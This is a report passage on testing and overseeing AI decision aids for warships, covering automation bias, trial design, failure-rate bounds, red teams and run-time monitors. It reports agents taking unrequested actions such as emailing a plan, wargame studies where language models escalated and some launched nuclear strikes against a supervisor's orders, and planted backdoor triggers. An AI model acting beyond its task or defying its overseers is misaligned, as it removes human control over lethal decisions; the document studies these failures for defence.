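The fourth requirement for the warship's panel is that it improves officers' decisions, which testers can check only by trying it on people. In such trials, researchers give people a display that includes some wrong advice and count how often they follow it. The researchers are looking mainly for automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into even obvious errors. Researchers also check whether people reject correct advice, because a crew that ignores a correct warning may lose the ship.

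### Designing a trial

The trial task should be close to the real one. For the warship, air warfare officers in a simulator should judge recorded tracks while they answer the radio and follow other aircraft. Each track needs a deadline taken from the time budget, because a trial without time limits will overstate how much of an explanation officers would absorb at sea.

The organisers assign officers at random to a display with explanations or one without. Both displays must show the same sensor readings, or the officers with explanations may do better only because they have more data. A third group works without the aid, so that the organisers can tell whether the aid itself is useful. A fourth could see an empty explanation, such as "this track matches patterns in the training data", to measure how much of any effect comes from the mere presence of an explanation. The National Academies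 committee cites research in which explanations risked over-reliance even when they told people nothing new.

Errors planted in a trial should be ones the real aid could make. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an Australian trial, 131 undergraduates each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time, because it had missed a factor such as rain or miscalculated its effect. On the more detailed of two displays, an attentive participant could spot the mistake, for example by noticing that the rain symbol was missing from the software's graph. In a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the software made a similar mistake that did not change its recommendation, so participants couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they saw something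 wrong.

Frequent errors like these may make people unusually suspicious, but a realistic error rate would require thousands of tracks, as in the test of the warship's panel. A navy could run one session with frequent errors to measure the effect of explanations. It could then run a longer session in which the first error comes late, to see whether officers are still checking.

Asking officers how much they trust the aid cannot replace measuring what they decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

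### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and officers have two options each time, so that rejecting a recommendation always reverses it. Persuasive explanations might change their decisions like this:

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86 | 89 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 9 |
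| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 90 |

Both groups were right 90% of the time, the same score an officer would get by accepting everything without looking. This figure alone would suggest that explanations made no difference, but officers with explanations caught one error in ten, compared with four in ten for those without them.

Whether the change does harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the total harm rises from 64 units to 91. The trial should also separate two kinds of wrong advice, because a captain who accepts a false "hostile" label may shoot down an airliner, while one who accepts a false "harmless" label may leave the ship open to attack.

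Psychologists use two numbers to describe such results. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and bias, written $c$, measures how readily they agree with either. If $H$ is the share of right advice that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong advice they accept, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A negative $c$ means a leaning towards agreement. In the example, explanations lower $d'$ from 1.4 to 1.0 and move $c$ from −1.0 to −1.8, so the officers agree more and discriminate less.

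### Experiments on the transparency model

Some of the best evidence for explanations comes from a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues on the three-level transparency model (what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen). Sixty young adults managed a group of uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended plans and was wrong in three of every eight decisions. According to figures quoted by the National Academies, displaying the software's reasons increased correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty increased correct acceptance by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. A navy should want this pattern because the extra information mainly helped people catch errors.

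Later trials with similar tasks have not reproduced the second half of that result. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), participants accepted 94% of correct advice with a highly transparent display and 88% with a moderately transparent one, but the more transparent display did not make them better overall at rejecting wrong advice.

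The 2024 trial with 131 undergraduates had much the same outcome. With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. Their sensitivity improved, but they also became more inclined to agree, and they rejected no more of the wrong advice even though the graph showed where the software had gone wrong. In another Australian trial, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Bhaskara had concluded in a 2017 review for Australia's defence science agency that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

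Part of the disagreement may come from how often the software was wrong. In the 2023 trial, people with the highly transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice when the software was usually reliable than when it often failed, probably because they had stopped looking closely. Mercado's software failed often enough to keep people alert. The warship's aid should rarely fail, so its crew may also stop looking closely at the panel.

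These experiments mostly used students, who had a few hours' practice and only one task. Studies of experts doing more realistic work, including ship navigation and nuclear plant control, have generally found that transparency improves performance. However, overall performance can improve even if operators catch no more errors, so a navy should look in those studies too for a separate count of errors caught.

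### Telling people how confident the software is

The 2024 trial also tested whether a confidence label helps. Half the participants saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. These effects cancelled out, so the labels did not improve accuracy.

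One reason is that even the lower figure was above 50%. Someone with no other information should accept advice that is right 60% of the time, so the label alone never justified choosing the other vehicle. It could only prompt participants to check more carefully, and the fuller display did not make them better at checking when confidence was low.

An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in 2006, had a better result with pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the software's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and some pilots always rejected it, which worked well on average but failed whenever the advice was right. For the warship, a "low confidence" warning will help most if the testers can show that the aid is wrong much more often when the warning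 is on.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The largest set of trials came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. DARPA had planned to test the systems on two common problems but then let the teams use many different ones. This gave a broader picture but made the methods harder to compare.

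*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 briefing by Turek, the programme's manager, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments. About 10,800 of them did the experiments unsupervised, many through websites that pay people for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. The results are therefore better evidence about the public than about military operators.

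Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave reasons, and that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The Australian transparency trials suggest the opposite about when explanations help. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, so these findings are better used as questions for a new trial than as figures for a specification.

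A team from Rutgers University showed radiologists examples that diagnostic software had chosen to explain its diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This could help someone testing a military decision aid, who wants to know how it will behave, but a captain using the aid needs to know whether an aircraft is hostile.

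Explanations also helped people look for faults. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in image-recognition software. In September 2020, a person using the tool outperformed the automated detectors of the time. The result fits Wood's argument that explanations are more useful to people looking for faults than to operators.

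### When an explanation is worth checking

University of Melbourne researchers, funded by Australia's defence science agency, developed a way to extract an AI system's reasons and present them to military commanders. The university's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments in which people allocated resources with help from an AI planner. They performed better and trusted the planner more when they saw its reasons. The page does not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the better performance could come entirely from people accepting more of the right advice.

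Members of the same group later measured over-reliance directly in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023), testing several kinds of explanation in a board game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, but they saved time and often made people more accurate, without making the task feel harder. A logistics staff might accept that trade-off for routine deliveries, where a wrong recommendation wastes fuel, but it would be much less acceptable to a warship's crew deciding whether to fire.

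Some explanations do make people more critical. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes experiments in which online workers solved mazes with an AI's help. The AI explained its answer either with written turn-by-turn directions or by highlighting the path. On difficult mazes, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, but the written directions did not. When both the maze and the explanation were easy, the explanation made no difference.

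People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. If a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, they can see the mistake at once, while checking written directions takes almost as long as solving the maze. On the warship, the officer can check "no reply to the identification signal" by looking at one indicator, but would need several minutes to check "flight pattern resembles earlier attacks". Developers should therefore prefer reasons that operators can confirm in the time available, provided these are the ones the system actually used.

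### Language models

Language models make the problem harder because they can write a plausible case for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

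An officer is unlikely to get an explanation that openly contradicts itself, especially from a newer, more fluent model. Providing sources is a more practical remedy for factual claims, but less so for judgements such as the supply convoy's route.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) reports a similar result. People who made more use of the model's explanations said they relied on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. These correlations were weak and do not establish causation. Looking at the evidence may make people more sceptical, or sceptical people may be more likely to look at it. A staff that uses Maven's assistants could test this by giving one group of analysts the model's summaries with its reasons and another group the same summaries with the original reports. The test could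 include some summaries that the reports contradict.

### Who follows an AI's advice

The largest experiment with an aircraft identification task gave participants no explanations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually saw a suggestion, which might be wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in training.

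Respondents changed their answer after 23% of suggestions. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people learn enough to trust AI before they learn its limits. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to the aid could make a sailor more likely to follow it blindly.

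However, people who changed their answers weren't necessarily over-relying on the advice, because it was sometimes right. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether a change corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of such changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps, but the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways.

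Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance that people would change their answers by less than two percentage points, and people who distrusted AI in general hardly responded to the description. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often, mostly regardless of who was advising them. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can reasonably represent junior personnel who identify aircraft. But trained crews know more about aircraft, work as a team and face consequences for a mistake, so a navy would have to repeat the experiment with its own crews.

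### Measures against over-reliance

One way to reduce over-reliance on AI advice is to make people decide before they see it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online workers, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation straight away, but people liked the most effective versions least.

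*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), a smaller study with 21 participants, compared two ways of using AI for investment decisions. One version gave recommendations, and the other asked participants for their own reasoning first and then commented on it. Commenting on their reasoning fitted better with how people thought and led to slightly better decisions, while the recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas.

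Horowitz and Kahn's respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to make a quick first judgement, which is about as long as the warship's officer has to read an explanation when the aircraft is fast. The same delay hardly matters for a helicopter 17 minutes away, so the display could hide the aid's estimate for a few seconds on slow tracks and show it immediately on fast ones. But the list is already advice, because it puts track 27 at the top before the officer has formed a view.

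Another remedy is to show users the reasons against a recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports two experiments in which members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. The software gave supporting reasons when a user's trust was low and opposing reasons when it was high. Tailoring the explanations this way reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

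An opposing reason takes only a few seconds to read, so it suits the warship better than a pause. Showing one every time could lead officers to reject good advice, but showing one selectively requires an estimate of each officer's trust. The software might base that estimate on how often the officer has recently agreed with it, which would be misleading if the officer agreed because the advice was right. The warship's panel always shows the strongest opposing evidence, so it needs no estimate, and the trial can count how often this causes officers to reject correct advice.

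In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to manage a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but they still did not check everything they needed to. Training on failures takes place before operators go on watch, but checking more takes longer, so it may still slow their decisions when an aircraft is approaching.

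Trainers can also use explanations after an exercise, when the crew has time to read them. One of the DARPA teams had people watch an AI system act and then assess it using a structured review. These people found more of the flaws in the system's reasoning, with fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations without the review. A trainer could replay a track that the aid misjudged for the warship's crew, stop before the outcome and ask what on the panel should have made them doubtful.

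Letting people choose how much explanation they see has had some success, and extra detail takes none of their time until they ask for it. National Intelligence University (2023) reports two studies in which performance and engagement improved when people could set the level of detail. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, developed a similar approach for people supervising teams of robots. Researchers were still testing the idea in 2025, when *Adaptable Automation Transparency* recruited 73 undergraduates for its first experiment.

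A unit's habits can undo all of these measures. The Patriot system that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003 was involved in shooting down an American fighter soon afterwards, and three people died in the two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If a captain routinely asks why an officer overruled the aid but never why an officer agreed with it, the crew will learn to agree. A trial on individual officers would miss this pressure, so at least some sessions should use a whole watch team with its usual commander.

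## Testing for unanticipated actions before use

In trials of explanations, the organisers plant the errors, so they learn how crews handle mistakes someone has anticipated. Before a system enters service, testers also have to look for unanticipated actions. They cannot write a test for a surprise, but they can list the ways surprises arise and choose tests that would expose each one.

### Kinds of unanticipated action

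| Kind | Invented example | Test most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A known kind of error in an unexpected place | The warship's aid occasionally mistakes airliners for bombers, but off one stretch of coast, where the radar misreads height, it does so daily | Separate scores for each area, aircraft type and sensor condition |
| A response to unfamiliar input | The aid gives a weather balloon a 97% probability of being hostile | Inputs from just outside the operating domain and far outside it |
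| Exploitation of a badly set objective | A supply planner, trained to maximise the share of its deliveries that arrive on time, stops scheduling deliveries on dangerous roads | Simulations that measure what commanders want (fuel at every unit) separately from the training score |
| Interaction between systems or with people | Two ships' aids each treat the other's estimate as new evidence, and both approach certainty on the strength of one radar report | Trials with linked systems and full crews |
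| An agent taking steps nobody asked for | An agent told to draft a convoy plan also emails it to the units | A sealed copy of the network with decoy accounts and a log of every step |

The supply planner's failure is hard to detect because its score rises as its behaviour gets worse. The agent may produce an excellent convoy plan, so testers who grade only the plan will miss the email. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their own agents took steps nobody had asked for.

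### Defining the domain and listing the hazards

Testers begin by specifying the operating domain, because they can't sample conditions that nobody has written down. For the warship's aid, this covers sea areas, weather, jamming, the number and types of aircraft, and which sensors may be broken. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence also requires teams to specify the distribution of the training and test data. These descriptions need to be specific enough to test, such as "up to 60 aircraft at once, at least one in twenty of them a helicopter" rather than "busy coastal waters".

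Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained on overhead pictures of flooded buildings in Houston. It would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different, even though "cities seen from above" would describe all three. They also worry about language models that companies advertise as all-purpose assistants, for jobs ranging from identifying enemy units to sending commands to drones. Without clear boundaries, operators are likely to use such an assistant for untested tasks, so its operating domain should include a list of permitted tasks.

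The next step is a hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong within those conditions and what harm would follow. British teams must do one for any hazards the AI introduces, including failures in its data. Since a decision support system does harm only through the people who use it, the analysis has to include them.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for this. Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, mark every point where information passes between them, and apply a standard list of possible failures to each point. They then adapt the failures to the system in question and trace the causes and effects of each one through the diagram. Six of the questions concern the machine's output, and the right-hand column applies them to the warship:

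| Question | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| How often is the output acceptable? | The aid is reliable for airliners but not for helicopters |
| Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most false alarms concern aircraft from the east |
| Does the same input always give the same output? | A language model rates the same intelligence report differently each time |
| Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | Tracks 27 and 31 swap places every few seconds |
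| Does the system take account of uncertainty and report it? | An old radar reading counts as much as a fresh one |
| Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the domain? | The estimate for an aircraft slightly faster than any in the recordings drops to zero |

Suppose tracks 27 and 31 keep swapping places at the top of the list. The operator reports track 27, but by the time the officer looks, track 31 is first. After this happens several times, the officer may ignore the list, or may give up trying to understand it and follow whatever is first. The makers could prevent this by having the system change the order only when one track has led by a set margin for several seconds.

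Larwood and colleagues trace a similar failure in an invented air traffic control system whose landing recommendations change too often for the controller to follow. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed an earlier opportunity to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The example shows how to use the method, but not whether it finds more hazards than other methods. The list will contain only what the participants can think of, so they should include operators, pilots and someone who knows civil air traffic.

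### Covering the domain and searching it

If the aid's operating domain has six conditions with four values each, such as four sea areas and four height bands, there are 4,096 combinations. About 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, and 64 can include every set of three. The aid's error about rescue helicopters occurs only when at least three values combine (low height, a course towards the ship and no identification reply), so a plan that covers only pairs could miss it. A single run per combination will also miss intermittent failures, so testers should repeat runs where the hazard analysis found the most danger.

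The test cases should include some that look easy. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) point out that learned systems make different mistakes from people. They describe a language model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father but answered that the surgeon was his mother, because the question resembled a well-known riddle with that answer. A military assistant could similarly misread an order that differs from the usual form in only one line.

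Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. If the aid misjudges one simulated flight in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 random flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A directed search can be much faster. It starts with a hostile flight that the aid identified correctly but with little confidence, makes small changes to the flight's height, speed and turns, and keeps those that lower the aid's estimate that the flight is hostile. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and colleagues used a related method on a prototype of ACAS X, an American collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely sequences of events that ended in a near collision. Engineers can use the results of such a search to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how common failures are, because the search selects for them.

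Both methods depend on the simulator. A simulator may reproduce the physics of radar well, but its simulated enemy pilots do only what a programmer expects. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, had been adequately validated. The British policy adds that AI can pick up on different features of synthetic data than a person would. Testers can check for this by recreating recorded flights in the simulator and comparing the aid's outputs on the recorded and simulated data.

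The last step is a trial with a full watch team and links to other ships' systems, since some problems appear only when people use the equipment together. For example, operators might discover that they can silence an annoying alert by deleting an aircraft's track and letting the radar find it again. They may not realise that this also erases the record that the aircraft ignored two radio warnings.

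### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the aid passes every one of $n$ independent runs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At two minutes each with a real crew, those would take 10,000 hours, or well over a year of continuous testing. A simulator could do them much faster, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated conditions.

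A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 1,000 after 3,000 runs. If engineers correct the fault and retrain the aid, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the bound, because they tested different software. JSP 936 requires teams to test old behaviour as well as new after an update, since retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

The runs must also be independent. If testers make 3,000 runs by varying each of 50 recorded flights in 60 minor ways, and the aid passes or fails all versions of a flight together, they have only 50 independent results, and the bound is 6%. The bound is also looser for rare groups. If only 30 of 3,000 independent runs involved rescue helicopters, the aid could still be wrong about one in ten rescue helicopters.

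Testers also have to decide what counts as a run. For the crew's purposes, it should be the whole approach of one aircraft, because even a small chance of error in each estimate adds up over many estimates. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is correct on about 95% of individual images but needs up to 30 images to inspect one large item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 images is 78.5%. The warship's aid might update its estimate for an aircraft 45 times in three minutes. If each update had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, about 4% of aircraft would get at least one bad estimate.

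### An enemy who chooses the cases

The 3/n bound assumes that cases in service come from the same mix as the test cases. An adaptive enemy breaks this assumption by choosing the cases. Suppose the aid fails to recognise an attacker only if it flies along an airway at an airliner's speed and height and sends a civil identification reply. If only one test flight in 100,000 fitted that description, the test result could be excellent, and accurate for the test mix. An enemy who discovered the weakness could fly every attack that way, and the aid would miss nearly all of them. Running another 300,000 test flights from the old mix would not help.

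JSP 936 requires British teams to analyse how an adversary could mislead the AI with false inputs or corrupt its training data. They can test this by giving a "red team" of pilots and engineers a copy of the aid and asking them to fool it. The red team should report how much effort it needed, such as "four people found a reliable method in 30 hours", because no formula converts such a result into a failure rate. Finding nothing in a month offers only some reassurance, since an enemy may have years to try.

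### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Explanations can reveal weaknesses in cases that the system got right, which a test score counts as successes. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses well in a widely used collection of photographs. Heat maps showed that it was relying on a photographer's tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures.

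Testers of the warship's aid can likewise read a sample of its explanations for tracks that it judged correctly. If officers find a reason strange, testers can change the input involved and see whether the aid still gets the right answer. But ordinary-looking explanations don't show that the aid is sound, since heat maps often missed a planted cue in the experiments with tagged X-rays. Explanations also don't reduce the number of clean runs that the 3/n bound requires.

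### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have looked for dangerous behaviour in language models by having them run imaginary countries. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of one model each played a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated early in the simulations, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

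In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and that changes to the scenario affected their choices. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found the same year that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that such results do not justify restricting these models. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Making its output less random reduced the score by up to 48%. However, they tested only a neutral starting scenario and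 did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. Their findings also mean that changing the instructions or settings can undo a good test result, so testers should treat both as part of the system.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions or surrender. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, twice because a random "accident" made a model's choice more extreme.

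GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Testers who had seen only the open-ended games might have called it cautious. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios, but a navy could do so by giving its planning assistant the same request with and without a deadline.

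Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The countries were fictional, there were rules for winning, and the models played leaders with assigned personalities. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. A model playing a reckless leader in a game may behave quite differently from one that summarises options for a staff officer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes simulations designed to be more realistic, with possible future conflict zones, modern military options, and measures of legal and moral harm.

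*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give rather than how they play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing the country or adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

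The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes output more random, so a different setting might give more consistent answers. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

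If a model recommends a nuclear option 10% of the time for a given prompt, a test of five runs has a 59% chance of missing it. Testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on added pressure. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the sentences that added pressure raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that language also mattered for some models, which recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

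The benchmark's multiple-choice format is a weakness because it left out steps such as sending a private signal or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. The benchmark also lacked answers from human experts, who might disagree with one another just as often. Newer models have since overtaken those in both 2026 studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an assistant would do now. The methods should stay useful for longer, since a navy can ask its own assistant the same question many times, with its real instructions, documents and tools, and vary the deadline, the country and the wording.

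### Official guidance and the people to apply it

JSP 936 requires teams to keep separate data for training the model, for the developers' own tests and for a separate verification team. They must demonstrate performance across the operating domain, including its edges, and show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside that domain. If they test on different equipment from the final system, they must analyse the differences. If too much doubt remains, they must not use AI.

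The policy's paragraphs on verification set no minimum number of runs and no maximum failure rate, but they let a team argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or system it replaces. The team can then use the existing error rate as a target. For example, if crews without the AI misidentify one aircraft in 500, about 1,500 runs without a misidentification would show that crews with it do no worse.

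American policy also calls for realistic testing, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has found gaps in the rules for weapons programmes in general. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers in planning, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven. Two members of Congress wrote in an August 2026 letter, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that it had not yet carried out any of them.

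The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The cuts were projected to save more than $300 million a year. According to the letter, the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a breakdown that adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, and shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

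GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff took on more programmes, some in areas where they lacked expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Coverage was thinnest for projects on a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026.

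By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its public annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn from earlier failures. A separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). An American programme that wants independent testers for a decision support system may therefore have to find and pay for them itself.

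## Limiting unanticipated actions in service

Even a well-tested system will encounter situations its testers missed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, concludes that neither design, testing nor mathematical verification can on its own guarantee that a system will behave only as anticipated. A navy therefore also needs limits that apply while the system is in use.

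### Where, when and for what

Some limits apply before anyone switches the system on. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the operating conditions in which they have shown that the AI performs acceptably, and to keep checking that conditions in service stay within them. On the warship, a card at the console might allow the aid to be used only in two named sea areas, with both radars working and no more than 60 aircraft on the display. The software can check most of these conditions itself and grey out the list when one is not met.

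CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision support system, and that units adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. CSET also recommends requiring operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination, and units to recertify regularly.

The case for such restrictions is indirect. Learned systems often do badly in conditions unlike those they were trained on, as the satellite image models did under simulated cloud, so keeping them out of such conditions should prevent errors. But a restriction works only if someone notices when the system is operating outside its permitted conditions. A ship's position is easy to check, while a change in enemy tactics may go unnoticed for weeks.

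### Restricting the outputs

Engineers can also restrict the system's outputs. They might stop the aid from raising an aircraft to "High" based on a single radar reading, or from treating a missing identification reply as evidence when the ship's receiver is broken. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested rules of this kind in April 2026. The rules were meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. The announcement gives no results.

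Every such rule can also delay or block a correct output. For example, a rule that makes the aid wait for another radar reading delays the warning of a real attacker by a few seconds. Testers should therefore count the correct warnings that each rule delays or suppresses, as well as the false ones it stops.

### A simple monitor over a complex component

A run-time monitor is a separate check on a system in use that blocks an action, raises a flag or hands over control when a limit is crossed. It can check for outputs that break a rule and for unfamiliar inputs, although the flags for unfamiliar inputs in the radar image experiment did not predict mistakes well.

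The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for a monitor that can override a learned component. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller can bring the machine to a safe state. The monitor measures the machine's condition and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller but don't need to understand the network.

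Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. The military has larger examples, such as the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. The aircraft has a system that checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the AI, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, as The Air Current reports.

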